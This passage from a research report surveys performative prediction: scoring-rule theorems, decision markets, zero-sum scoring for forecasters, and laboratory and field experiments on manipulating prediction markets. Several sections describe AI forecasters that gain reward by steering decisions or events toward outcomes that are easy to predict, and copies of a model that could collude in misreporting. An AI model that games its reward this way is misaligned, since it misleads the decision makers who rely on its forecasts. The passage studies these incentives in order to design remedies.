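where f′(r) is the forecast's influence, the number of points by which the event moves for each point of forecast. Here it is 0.5.

A forecaster can gain by exaggerating for the same reason that a trader who holds shares may want to interfere with an event. At b = $1,000, a forecaster who reports 70% receives $847 more if the product ships on time than if it is late. Raising the report by one point adds half a point to the chance of the larger payment, which is worth about $4.24. The report is then half a point too high, which costs the forecaster only a few cents. At b = $100,000, the gain and the cost are both a hundred times larger.

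### When the size of the reward matters again

The size of the stake matters when the forecaster also cares about something that does not grow with the score. Suppose the forecaster will sell $500 of advertising if the forecast reaches 95%. With a stake of b = $1,000, reporting 95% instead of 90% costs it about $22, so it reports 95%. With b = $100,000, the same change costs about $2,200, so it reports 90%. The larger stake outweighs the advertising, but the forecast stays above the honest 70%.

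A competing motive can also favour honesty. If the forecaster would lose $50 of repeat business by exaggerating, it will report 70% at b = $10, because exaggerating would earn it only 66 cents. At b = $1,000 exaggerating would earn it $66, so it will exaggerate despite losing the business. The weight on the forecasting score similarly matters for an AI system trained on several rewards at once.

If influencing the event takes effort, there is again an upper limit on the stake. Suppose the parts makers ignore the forecast unless the forecaster spends $200 on publicising it. Publicity raises the expected reward by 0.066b, so the forecaster gains from buying it only if b is above about $3,030. At a lower stake nobody reacts to the forecast, and the honest report is best. A tamperer makes the same comparison between a fixed cost and a profit that grows with b.

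### Honest reports as fixed points

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) treat a forecast p as honest if it is a fixed point, f(p) = p, where f(p) is the event's probability after everyone has read the forecast. At least one fixed point exists if f is continuous. There is exactly one if any change in the forecast changes the event's probability by at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of that change.

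In one example with several fixed points, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers' reactions make forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all self-fulfilling. Under the logarithmic payment, an honest 10% and an honest 90% both earn 0.368b, so the system has no incentive to choose the calm forecast over the alarming one. It earns the most, 0.441b, by being slightly dishonest and reporting about 97%. That report produces a 94% chance of a run, whereas a forecast of 10% would have produced a 10% chance.

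Oesterheld and colleagues show that no choice of proper score removes the problem in general. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster without influence has a single best report, the honest one. For every such rule, they construct a case with exactly one fixed point in which another report earns more than the fixed point does. They also prove that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report has zero probability of being a fixed point strictly between 0 and 100%.

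This is because, as in the launch example, a tiny change in the report at a fixed point barely reduces accuracy but changes the event's probability. The forecaster gains from changing that probability unless the forecast has no influence at that point or both outcomes pay the same. Under the logarithmic score, both outcomes pay the same only at a report of 50%.

Oesterheld and colleagues also limit how large the error can be. For a yes-or-no question, the bound amounts to

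|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |G′(p)| / G″(p)

L is the greatest influence the forecast can have, and G(p) is the expected score of an honest forecaster when the event has probability p. G′ measures how much the forecaster gains from making the event more likely, and G″ measures how heavily the rule penalises small errors. Multiplying the score by b multiplies both G′ and G″ by b, so the bound stays the same.

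The shape of the rule does affect the bound. The ratio never exceeds 0.224 for the logarithmic rule, but reaches 0.5 for the quadratic rule. With an influence of 0.5, the error is at most about 11 points under the logarithmic rule and 25 under the quadratic. In the launch example, a forecaster facing the quadratic rule reports 100%, and the product then has an 85% chance of shipping on time.

In simulations of yes-or-no questions where the event's probability changes linearly with the forecast, the worst errors reached these bounds for influences up to 0.5. The errors shrank at higher influences, because almost any forecast is nearly correct when the probability closely follows it.

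Oesterheld and colleagues then generated 1,000 random cases with five possible outcomes and a quadratic score, and obtained results for 948. The distance between the best report and the probabilities it produced averaged 0.10, which is about the distance created by moving seven points of probability from one outcome to another. Half of the cases fell between 0.042 and 0.138. The best report was farther from the honest forecast, at an average distance of 0.152. The error was only loosely correlated with influence (0.31), and the position of the fixed point mattered more. Because the reactions were randomly generated, these figures show that sizeable errors are easy to produce, but not how large they would be for a real forecast.

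### Changing the rule or the way the forecaster learns

For yes-or-no questions, a sponsor can make the error as small as it likes by changing the shape of the scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues use a rule in which G′ grows exponentially, G′(p) = e^(Kp). G″(p) is then K times G′(p), so the error is at most L/K. If the influence L is 0.5, setting K to 50 keeps the forecast within one percentage point of the truth.

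Such a rule is hard to use because its penalties vary so much with the true probability. With K = 50, the penalty for a one-point mistake is about 4,200 times as large when the true probability is 67% as when it is 50%. Between 25% and 75% the factor is about 72 billion, so a mistake that cost one cent at 25% would cost about $720 million at 75%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a similar guarantee must have penalties that vary exponentially. They warn that an AI model trained with such a rule might forecast much worse near 50% than near 67%.

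The exponential rule also favours one outcome, because an honest forecaster's reward always rises with the probability of the outcome it is asked about. A newspaper using this rule to forecast the bank run should therefore ask for the probability that no run occurs. The system would then choose the calm fixed point, with a forecast close to 90%. But if a forecaster could act on the event directly, the rule would offer an enormous reward for making the favoured outcome certain.

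Even this remedy fails when there are three or more outcomes, such as shipping on time, shipping late and cancelling the product. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the sponsor knows only a limit on the forecast's influence, every proper scoring rule then leaves some unavoidable error. When the influence is small, this error grows at least in proportion to it.

A sponsor who controls how the forecaster learns can have it treat the latest probability as fixed and match it, instead of letting it choose a report and the resulting probability together. If the launch forecast starts at 50%, the chance of shipping on time becomes 60%. The next forecast is 60%, which produces 65%, and the sequence settles at 70%. In the bank example, a starting forecast below 60% leads to 10%, and one above 60% leads to 90%. The forecasts become honest, but the starting point determines whether customers stay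 calm or panic.

Prediction markets can have a similar effect. In a model by Oesterheld and colleagues, the equilibrium forecast is close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight in the market. The benefit comes from dividing influence among many traders, not from changing the total reward.

### Audits and flat fees

A sponsor may be able to check a forecaster's work and fine the forecaster for dishonesty. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models audits that are more likely to catch larger misreports. In the model, an honest forecast is the probability that the event had before anyone read the forecast. In one version, the event's probability moves towards the forecast, as in the launch example. In the other, confident forecasts push the probability back towards 50%, as when voters stay at home because their candidate seems certain to win.

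Chan proves that no fine is large enough to make the honest report exactly optimal under a strictly proper rule in either version, except when the original probability is 0, 50% or 100%. Larger fines do make the lie smaller. Suppose the launch forecaster loses b times the squared error of its forecast, and a misreport of d has a d² chance of incurring a $10,000 fine, so that a ten-point exaggeration has a 1% chance. With an original probability of 70%, Chan's formula gives a report of 71% at b = $1,000, 80% at b = $10,000, and 100% at b = $30,000 or more. Raising the stake tenfold has the same effect on the report as cutting the fine to a tenth, so a sponsor who relies on audits should keep the stake low or raise the fine with it.

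Chan's solution is to pay a flat fee. The forecaster then has only the fine to consider, which it minimises by being honest. This in effect sets the stake to zero, so the forecaster also has no reward for researching the question. Chan acknowledges that an auditor must know something about the true probability, that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as an accurate one, and that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

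The standard of honesty also causes problems when forecasts push events towards 50%. In that version, a candidate with a 90% chance of winning before publication has only a 64% chance after an honest forecast of 90%. The audit rewards a forecast that was right when written but misleads anyone who relies on it afterwards.

### Forecasts that choose an action

Many forecasts affect events because somebody uses them to make a decision. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. No forecast for them can be honest, because a forecast of 90% triggers the care that lowers the risk to 20%, and a forecast of 20% leaves the risk at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is 70%, the highest that does not trigger extra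 care, so these patients are left with the 90% risk.

The hospital could instead ask for two conditional forecasts, one for each treatment, but it can check only the forecast for the treatment it chooses. A forecaster can truthfully predict a 90% risk without extra care and falsely predict an even higher risk with it, so that the hospital withholds the care. The forecaster then earns more than if it had honestly predicted a 20% risk with extra care, because an outcome with a 90% chance is easier to predict than one with a 20% chance.

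Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that a single forecaster creates this problem under any symmetric scoring rule if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the decision maker does not have to put a value on each one. In their example, as Hudson recounts it, one action has a 50% chance of success and another 25%. Under the logarithmic payment, an honest forecaster expects to earn nothing from the first action. If it claims that the first action has only a 20% chance, the decision maker takes the second, and the forecaster's accurate 25% earns 0.131b on average, which is more than honesty earns at every positive value of b. Nobody discovers the lie, because the decision maker never tries the first action.

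Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. The organiser runs one prediction market for each possible action and cancels all trades on the actions that the decision maker rejects. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how a trader can exploit this design. In the paper's example, a company is choosing between solar and wind energy, and the market gives solar a 67% chance of making a profit and wind 40%. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar has only a 33% chance.

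If the trader corrects only the solar price, the company chooses wind, the organiser cancels the solar trades, and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company chooses solar, even though the trader believes solar has only a one-in-three chance of success. Under the quadratic rule, the trader then expects to earn 2/9 of a unit of score, or about $222 if a unit is worth $1,000.

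### Trying every action

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues restore honest reporting by having the decision maker choose at random, with some chance of taking every action. They divide the score for the chosen action by the probability of choosing it, so the score for an action the firm takes 1% of the time is multiplied by 100. The larger score offsets the lower chance of receiving it. Traders therefore expect the same reward as they would in separate markets that all paid out, and cannot expect to gain by steering the decision.

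Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question from each exam. If students know which question the assistant is likely to choose, they will neglect the rest. If the assistant might choose any question, and gives more weight to the ones he or she is less likely to choose, every question is worth the same effort.

They prove that every action must have some chance of being taken, because a trader has no reason to be accurate about an action the decision maker will never take. They acknowledge that this requirement can be hard to accept, since a manager choosing between two developers would have to be willing to hire the slower one. Hudson adds that people often cannot commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and that training an AI system on very unlikely actions would require very large amounts of data.

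The larger payments also increase the sponsor's possible loss. At b = $1,000, the sponsor of a two-outcome market that opens at 50% can lose at most $693. If the market concerns an action with a 1% probability, that limit rises to $69,315. Chen and colleagues calculate the lowest probability a sponsor can afford to give an action by dividing the maximum loss before scaling by the budget. With $10,000 to spend, the firm has to give the action a probability of at least 6.9%.

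Traders likewise need a hundred times as much capital to correct the price for a 1% action. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance mechanism that passes the sponsor's risk to a third party. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how traders can buy and sell contracts instead of reporting probabilities. Their expected payoff is the same as under the scoring rule, but the distribution of actual payoffs may differ. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) use this kind of score to train simulated agents that each hold part of the information needed for a series of decisions.

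All of this assumes that traders can affect outcomes only through their reports. A trader who can also tamper with the event has much more to gain when the plan is one that is rarely chosen. Suppose the firm has a backup launch plan that it will choose 1% of the time, and the plan's market stands at 50% with b = $1,000. A saboteur can bet on a delay before the firm makes its random choice, then act only if the backup plan comes up. The saboteur then makes $69,315 on the bet, far more than the cost of a $5,000 sabotage. If the firm chooses the main plan, it cancels the bet and the saboteur spends nothing.

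The saboteur pays only after seeing which plan the firm has chosen, so dividing by the probability does not cancel out in the saboteur's case. To deter the sabotage, b must be below 0.01 × $5,000/0.693, or about $72, instead of $7,213. But traders pay for research before the choice, so a $50 supplier survey that shifts the backup plan's chances by ten points still requires b = $2,483. No value of b satisfies both conditions unless the firm chooses the backup plan at least 34% of the time.

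The sabotage would affect only one decision in a hundred, so the firm might tolerate the risk. It would also have to protect the random draw, because a trader who expects to make $82 from the backup market could expect about $8,200 by rigging the draw.

### Paying experts with shares in the result

A decision maker who needs only a good recommendation can avoid the random choice. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a sponsor who asks an expert for the best action and a prediction of its result, then follows the advice. They prove that payments reward honest advice only if they work like shares in the sponsor's project, with the shares either given to the expert or sold to the expert at rising prices.

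Suppose each share pays 0.01% of the profit from a product launch. The firm sells the first share for almost nothing and raises the price by one cent after each sale. If the best launch plan has an expected profit of $60,000, a share is worth $6, so the expert buys about 600 shares, which reveals the expected profit. The shares pay $3,600 on average and cost $1,800, for an expected gain of $1,800. If the expert instead recommends a plan with an expected profit of $40,000, they can expect to gain at most $800.

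Doubling the number of shares available at each price doubles the expert's gain from every plan, so the expert still recommends the same plan, though more research becomes worthwhile. The larger reward doesn't encourage sabotage, because the expert loses money when the project does badly. Oesterheld and Conitzer extend this result to several experts and conclude that, in general, none of them can be allowed to profit from the project's failure. The expert could still gain by inflating the reported profit.

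The sponsor learns less with these payments than it would from a forecast. They cannot give the expert a strict incentive to report anything about the recommended plan's result beyond its expected value, such as the probability of a particular outcome or the spread of possible profits. Paying for accurate details of that kind would encourage the expert to recommend whichever plan was easiest to predict. The sponsor also cannot pay experts according to how much they change its mind. An expert whose information turns out to be useless still expects a reward.

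Hudson objects that the sponsor has to put a value on every outcome. A firm can often use profit, but a hospital or government may find it much harder to express what it wants as a number.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's own proposal uses at least two forecasters and pays each one its score minus the average score of the others, so the payments add up to zero. If a decision makes the outcome easier to predict, everyone's score rises equally and nobody gains. Forecasters therefore have no reason to steer the decision towards predictable results.

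Hudson proves that this works if all the forecasters have the same information and the decision maker relies on the most favourable forecast for each action. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the true probabilities, and all forecasts for that action are honest.

Suppose plan A has a 50% chance of shipping on time and plan B has a 25% chance. If one forecaster reports 20% for plan A and the other reports the truth, the firm still chooses plan A, and the liar expects to lose 0.223b to the honest forecaster. If both report 20% for plan A, the firm chooses plan B, but either forecaster could then gain 0.223b in expectation by telling the truth. Exaggerating plan B's chance also fails, because a forecaster who reports 60% for it expects to lose 0.253b when the firm tries it.

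Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule that achieves this must have the zero-sum form, and concludes that ordinary training is unlikely to produce the right incentives by accident. When there are many actions, the decision maker can compare groups of them and repeatedly discard half, so choosing among 1,000 actions takes about ten comparisons. A decision maker who also wants honest forecasts for actions they don't take can choose at random among the acceptable actions, without having to risk a terrible one.

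Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions. A simulated decision maker tended to choose the actions with the best-looking forecasts, and training allowed the networks to raise their scores by influencing that choice. Networks trained on an ordinary score became the most accurate about the chosen action, but their accuracy across all the actions improved early and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, accuracy across all the actions kept rising, and the decision maker did significantly better.

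In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer the decision. Zero-sum training between identical copies reduced this behaviour about as well as training that ignored the forecast's effect on the decision. This was expected, since the two methods adjust the network in almost the same way. Zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of the network reduced the steering faster and further than ignoring the effect. The experiments show that the mechanism works in a small artificial setting where the designer knows how the forecast influences the decision.

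The theorem depends on the forecasters having the same information. Suppose the second forecaster knows nothing about the two launch plans and reports 50% for both, and the firm averages the forecasts. The second forecaster's score is then zero whatever happens, so subtracting it changes nothing. The first forecaster can report 20% for plan A and 25% for plan B, which makes the averages 35% for A and 37.5% for B. Plan B then looks better, and the first forecaster earns the same 0.131b as a forecaster working alone. Copies of one AI model are more likely to know the same things, but Hudson regards differences in information as an open theoretical problem.

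Copies create a different difficulty if one operator collects all their rewards. When both copies understate plan A, each scores zero, just as they would if both were honest. Either copy could gain 0.223b by telling the truth, but the other would lose the same amount, so the operator would be no better off. An operator with even a small outside interest in plan B can therefore have both copies lie without losing any reward, whatever the value of b. If the operator's copy faced an independent forecaster instead, the operator would lose reward by having it lie.

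Even among independent, equally informed forecasters, zero-sum scoring removes only the incentive to influence the decision. A forecaster that can act on the event directly can still profit by making its rivals' forecasts wrong, as in the earlier example of bribing a candidate to drop out. It gains as much from causing a surprise as a market trader does. If a plan has a 90% chance of success and sabotaging it costs $5,000, b has to stay below about $2,170 to deter sabotage, compared with about $15,400 for a forecaster working alone.

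## Laboratory and field experiments on distorting market prices

In theory, a distorted price recovers quickly if other traders can recognise the distortion and afford to bet against it. Researchers have tested this in laboratories by paying some participants to mislead the people watching a market, and in real markets by placing bets at random and recording how long prices took to recover. Some distortions disappeared within minutes, while others were still visible two months later.

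### Early experiments in which manipulators failed

Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published one of the earlier laboratory tests in 2006. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes its design. Participants traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of them learned one amount that it would not pay, and the rest learned the other, so together they could work out the payoff. In some markets, certain traders also received a bonus that depended on the median trading price, which gave them a reason to push the price up. This had little effect because the other traders knew which way they would push and allowed for it. Hanson and Oprea's model predicts the same response when traders know a manipulator's average target.

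In 2007, Oprea and colleagues added observers, who watched the market without trading and guessed whether the asset would pay 100 or nothing. The manipulators earned a bonus that rose with the share of observers who guessed a particular answer. They tried to move the price, but the observers' guesses were no less accurate than in markets without manipulators.

Deck and colleagues point out that the manipulators in both experiments bore their own trading losses. Several manipulators also shared a goal, so each would have preferred to let the others take the losses.

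### A manipulator with a third of the money

Deck and colleagues then designed an experiment to favour the manipulator. Eight traders each started every three-minute round with 300 units of experimental currency, worth $1.50. They traded a contract that paid 100 units if the answer was "black" and nothing if it was "white". Each trader received a private clue that had a two-thirds chance of being right.

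In 16 of the 20 rounds, a manipulator joined the market with 1,200 units, which was four times as much as any other trader had and a third of all the money in the market. The manipulator knew the answer and was paid according to how 30 forecasters, who watched the market, divided a budget between black and white. The manipulator earned $6.25 for the round if the forecasters put half of their money on the wrong answer and $12.50 if they put all of it there, regardless of trading profits or losses. Traders and forecasters knew that a manipulator might be present, but not in which rounds.

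Without manipulators, the average price in each round had a correlation of 0.69 with the probability implied by all eight clues together, where 1 would be a perfect match. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. The forecasters did no better than guessing, and those without previous experience tended to back the wrong answer.

These manipulators had no reason to care about losses, so a higher stake could not have deterred them. They still made a trading profit in almost 70% of the rounds they joined, while the ordinary traders in those rounds lost 9% of their money on average. The manipulators knew the answer, so they may have profited from the traders' mistaken offers while also distorting the price.

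The order book still contained useful information. Manipulators took part in 57% of trades but placed only 22% of the offers to buy and sell, because they often accepted other people's offers. The balance between buy and sell offers therefore still reflected what the ordinary traders knew. The five most successful forecasters followed this balance and largely ignored prices, while the five least successful followed prices. Deck and colleagues ask whether a more sophisticated manipulator could exploit forecasters who trusted the order book, for example by placing misleading offers.

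The experiment had only one session with manipulators and one in each of two conditions without them. The difference in market accuracy therefore comes from comparing three groups of eight traders, although each group traded for 20 rounds.

### When decision makers suspect manipulation

An accurate price can be of little use if the people meant to use it do not trust it. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, tested this with groups of eight traders and four managers. The managers watched the trading and then voted on a policy.

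In each round, one of three possible states was true, and each state had its own contract, which paid out if that state was true. Four traders learned that one of the false states was false, and the other four learned that the second false state was false. Each manager gained £4 if the managers chose the policy that matched the true state, lost £4 if they chose either of the other two policies, and gained £1 if they kept the status quo. The researchers paid participants for only two rounds, chosen at random.

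Two of the eight traders were potential manipulators. In some rounds they had the same interests as everyone else, but in others each would gain £10 if the managers chose the policy for the state that the two knew to be false. They started with the same cash and contracts as the other traders, so together they held a quarter of the market's resources. Each trader's account was worth only £2.50 at the start, so the £10 could easily outweigh any trading losses.

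In seven sessions, the researchers announced whether manipulators were active in each round. In another seven, the managers and ordinary traders knew only that there was a 50% chance that manipulators were active.

| Manipulators active | Announced to everyone | Rounds in which the true state had the highest price | Votes for the policy with the highest price | Rounds in which managers chose the correct policy |
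|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 93% | 89% | 93% |
| No | No | 95% | 76% | 76% |
| Yes | Yes | 75% | 59% | 59% |
| Yes | No | 68% | 58% | 43% |

In rounds without manipulators, uncertainty about their presence made managers less willing to follow the ranking of prices, even though the ranking was no less accurate. Managers would have earned an average of £3.74 by always backing the highest-priced state, but their actual votes were worth £2.37. The fall in correct decisions from 93% to 76% could be partly due to chance, since each figure comes from 42 rounds, but managers also voted for the status quo significantly more often.

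These managers had reason to be cautious, because they could not tell which rounds had manipulators. But always following the highest price in the unannounced sessions would have earned them £2.42 on average, compared with £1 from the status quo.

When manipulators were active, managers would still have gained on average by following prices. Instead, their votes were worth less than the £1 they could have had by ignoring the market. In the announced sessions, 30% of votes went to a policy other than the one with the highest price or the status quo. Some caution would have helped, because the highest price was usually right when it was far above the others. When it was at least four times the next highest, it pointed to the true state in 25 of 28 rounds with manipulators. But in five of the 14 sessions, managers would have done better in the manipulated rounds by always keeping the status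 quo than by always following the market.

### Why the laboratory results differ

The manipulator's budget explains part of the difference. In Deck and colleagues' experiment, the manipulator had as much money as four of the eight traders combined. But the manipulators in Choo and colleagues' experiment made prices less accurate even though they had no more money than anyone else. They stood to gain several times more outside the market than they could lose by trading.

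The effect of manipulation also depended on what the other traders knew. Hanson, Oprea and Porter's traders could correct for manipulation because they knew that it would push the price up. In the later experiments, manipulators wanted people to believe something false, so a trader who did not know the truth could not tell which way the manipulators would push the price. In Choo and colleagues' experiment, announcing the manipulators' presence raised the share of rounds in which the true state had the highest price only from 68% to 75%.

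In Hanson and Oprea's model, a manipulator's losses pay for extra research, which the later experiments also left out. Deck and Choo gave each trader a piece of information for free and no way to find more. Real markets might recover better if traders can do research and the profit from correcting the price covers the cost of that research.

### Bets at racetracks and in election markets

In the 1990s, the economist Colin Camerer tested whether he could manipulate racetrack odds by betting on horses chosen at random. Winning bettors share the money that everyone has staked, and the odds on a horse depend on how much of that money is bet on it. According to *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025), Camerer cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes, and their effect on the odds seems to have disappeared within about 20.

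Cancelling a bet removes its direct effect on the odds, so Camerer was testing whether other people would copy it. Apparently few did, since Rhode and Strumpf (2006) report in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* that the final odds were almost identical to those of similar horses he had left alone. They add that a bettor with inside information would normally wait until just before the race, because an early bet could attract others and reduce the winnings. Other bettors therefore had little reason to treat an early bet as a sign of inside information.

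Rhode and Strumpf studied manipulation in three US election markets. On 15 October 2004, one trader on the online exchange TradeSports sold enough contracts on George W. Bush's re-election to push the price from 54 to 10 in three minutes. Other traders largely reversed the fall within the next three minutes. An attack on 13 September had lowered the price by 13 points over 14 minutes, and its effect lasted about another 45 minutes.

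The October trader invested about $20,000 in a market that attracted more than $15 million in trades, and would have lost over 10% of the investment by buying the contracts back immediately. But the *Wall Street Journal* and *Time* covered the fall in price, and a full-page advertisement in the *Journal* would have cost $200,000. If the trader wanted publicity, the attack succeeded even though the price recovered. Rapid correction does little to stop a manipulator who needs the false price for only a few minutes.

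Rhode and Strumpf also collected 3,701 daily betting odds from New York newspapers between 1880 and 1944. Party officials bet openly in this market, where wagers peaked in 1916 at $158 million in 2000 dollars. The newspapers contained 19 accusations that someone had bet to distort the odds, and another 27 of bluffs or sham bets. In presidential races, prices moved 2 to 12 points around the alleged attacks and returned to near their earlier range within about two days. Prices in state and city races seem to have taken longer to recover. These episodes are weak evidence because some accusations may have been false and genuine news may have caused some of the price changes.

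In a controlled test, one of the two researchers bet on the 2000 presidential election in the Iowa Electronic Markets, where about 1,000 people traded under the $500 investment limit. The researcher made 11 sets of trades, using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to decide which candidate to support. The trades totaled $3,116, about 2% of the market's volume. The researcher traded late in the evening, when few others were likely to be active.

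On average, the trades moved the price by about 4% of its value in the first half hour. Half of this change disappeared within two hours and all of it within 12. Iowa ran two markets on the same election, one on who would win the most votes and another on each candidate's share of the vote. When the researcher traded in only one of them, the price in the other barely moved, which suggests that people did not mistake the trades for news. When the researcher traded in both, as someone with real information might have done, the effect lasted about a day.

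Eleven sets of trades on one election are too few to detect a small, lasting effect, because prices also move for many other reasons over days and weeks. Rasooly and Rozzi therefore spread their own bets across hundreds of markets.

### Random bets in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi ran their experiment on Manifold, a website where users create markets on almost any question. Users traded in a currency called mana, which they could buy with dollars but could not exchange back. They could donate their winnings to charity at 100 mana to the dollar, and Manifold ranked them by profit. Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups, raising the price by 5 percentage points in one, lowering it by 5 points in another and leaving the third alone. Artificial intelligence was the most common subject, with 103 markets.

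The bets created a gap of about 10 points between the average prices of the raised and lowered groups. It narrowed to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 (plus or minus about 2.6) after 60 days. The 60-day gap is 5.9 points without the 46 markets that had already resolved by then. Traders had removed less than half of the distortion after two months, and most of the first month's correction came in the first week.

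The table shows the gap after one week in different types of market. Comments, traders and total volume are divided at the median.

| Feature of the market | Gap with the feature, or above the median | Gap without it, or below the median | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 points | 8.1 points | 4% |
| Number of traders | 6.7 points | 8.3 points | 6% |
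| Number of comments | 6.9 points | 8.4 points | 7% |
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 points | 7.7 points | 10% |
| Total trading volume | 6.9 points | 8.1 points | 19% |

Metaculus, another forecasting site, publishes probabilities that give Manifold traders a benchmark unaffected by the manipulation. The benchmark's apparent benefit fits the theory that distortions last longer when people treat the market price itself as information. But only about 9% of the markets had such a benchmark, so the estimate of this benefit is imprecise.

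Prices corrected faster in markets with more traders or more volume, but some distortion remained. After a week, the gap was still 6.3 points in the quarter of markets with the most traders (56 on average) and 5.4 points in the quarter with the highest total volume.

These distortions lasted much longer than those in the Iowa and TradeSports markets, probably partly because those markets concerned presidential elections that many people were following, while the typical Manifold market in the sample had attracted only 27 traders. The size of the price change may also have mattered, since a sudden fall from 54 to 10 without any news looks suspicious, but a five-point move could easily reflect somebody's opinion. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that a manipulator could do better than they did by making repeated bets of different sizes in the same market.

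### What it costs to move a thin market

To stay within their budget, Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any Manifold market in which moving the price by 5 points would have cost more than 200 mana, or $2. They note that this mainly excluded markets with prices close to 0% or 100%, but it also means the sample contains no deep markets.

The limit means that traders have very little to gain by correcting a price. If a trader can raise the price from 50% to 55% for $2, the market is about as deep as an LMSR with b = $19. Someone who reverses that move can expect to gain about 10 cents if 50% was the right price. This may explain much of the persistence, since few people would read about a question for so little.

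In late 2024, Manifold introduced markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars nearly one for one, and Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 of them. They moved each price up or down by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. The initial 8-point gap between the two groups narrowed to 5.9 points after one day and 4.6 after six days, a reduction of about 42%, compared with 25% after a week in the main experiment.

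At a price of 50%, a cost of $15.72 corresponds to an LMSR with b of about $190. Correcting the price would earn about 60 cents on average, roughly six times the most a trader could expect in a similar mana market. The larger reward may have led to faster correction, but the real-money markets also tended to be more active. Among markets with some trading in the previous 24 hours, traders removed 43% of the distortion in the real-money markets and 51% in the mana markets. The real-money sample is too small to show whether the currency made a difference.

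Some markets on the largest exchanges are also thin. In March 2026, about $370 would have been enough to lower the price of a Polymarket contract on whether the AI company Anthropic would reach a $500 billion valuation from 90% to 75%. The market's depth was similar to that of an LMSR with b = $2,000. If 90% was the right price, a trader who corrected the move would have made about $150 on average, a much stronger incentive than the 10 cents available on Manifold. Lowering the price again after a correction would have required more money.

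### Simulations of very large traders

In 2024, a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump through Polymarket and temporarily raised the price. Experimenters cannot easily reproduce trades of this size, but *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* uses simulations to estimate what share of a market's money a large trader, or "whale", would need to distort the price.

The simulated market has 100 ordinary traders, who repeatedly receive new and fairly accurate information about an election. The whale ignores this information and always values the contract 10 points too high. To cause a meaningful error, the whale needs about 40% of the market's money, or about 67 times as much as the average ordinary trader has.

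The 40% figure is not a general threshold for safety. A simplified version of the model gives the long-run error as

error in the price = whale's share of the money × error in the whale's valuation

A whale with 40% of the money and a valuation 10 points too high therefore raises the price by 4 points, as does one with 10% of the money and a valuation 40 points too high. A manipulator willing to lose money can bid as if an unlikely event were certain, and so needs a much smaller share of the money to move the price as much.

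The same formula roughly explains the flat prices in Deck and colleagues' experiment. Suppose the traders' clues imply a price of 80, and a manipulator with a third of the money trades as if the contract were worthless. The price falls to about 53. If the clues imply 20 and the manipulator trades as if the contract were certain to pay, the price rises to about 47. Observers could learn very little from such a small difference.

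The simulated traders correct the price more slowly when they are reluctant to change their minds. If they simply adopt the market price as their own estimate, the price can also swing back and forth, but moderate copying has little effect on the recovery. As in the theory, well-informed traders profit from the whale's mistakes. But the simulation gives them accurate information for free, which makes correction easier than in a market where traders have to pay for research.

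### Experiments that come closest to varying the stake

None of these experiments randomly assigned different subsidies to otherwise identical markets. The Manifold markets with more traders and volume may have been about better-known subjects, where people could more easily tell whether a price was wrong. A sponsor who doubles b in an obscure market adds depth but does not necessarily attract informed traders. High volume can also be a sign of manipulation. In Deck and colleagues' experiment, the average round had about 26 trades with a manipulator and 16 without one.

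In one session without manipulators, Deck and colleagues gave each trader 450 units of cash instead of 300, to check whether extra cash alone would affect accuracy. The correlation between prices and the combined clues did not improve; it was 0.59, compared with 0.69 in the original session. But they also changed the exchange rate, so traders could hold more contracts without having more real money at stake. Each trader's starting cash was still worth $1.50, and the payout on a winning contract fell from 50 cents to 33 cents.

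The Iowa experiment offers another indirect comparison, because the market grew as the election approached. Prices recovered within about two and a half hours of the earlier trades. Five hours after the later trades, about half of the initial effect remained, and the effect took about a day to disappear. Rhode and Strumpf found this surprising, since the larger market presumably had more people watching it. They suggest that the newer traders may have been less experienced and easier to mislead.

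Rasooly and Rozzi also expect a price change of the same size to last longer in a very valuable market, partly because cautious or poorly funded traders would find it harder to reverse. An expensive trade might also seem more likely to come from somebody with real information. In their simulation, 11 traders of equal wealth eventually reversed only about 40% of a 5-point change, while 61 traders reversed 82%.

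Researchers could test directly whether a larger subsidy slows the correction of distorted prices by running many copies of one market, varying b at random and offering manipulators the same outside reward in each. They would also need to vary how much money the other traders have. The experiment would need many human participants, though traders built on language models could make the repetition cheaper.

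## Tampering with outcomes in real markets

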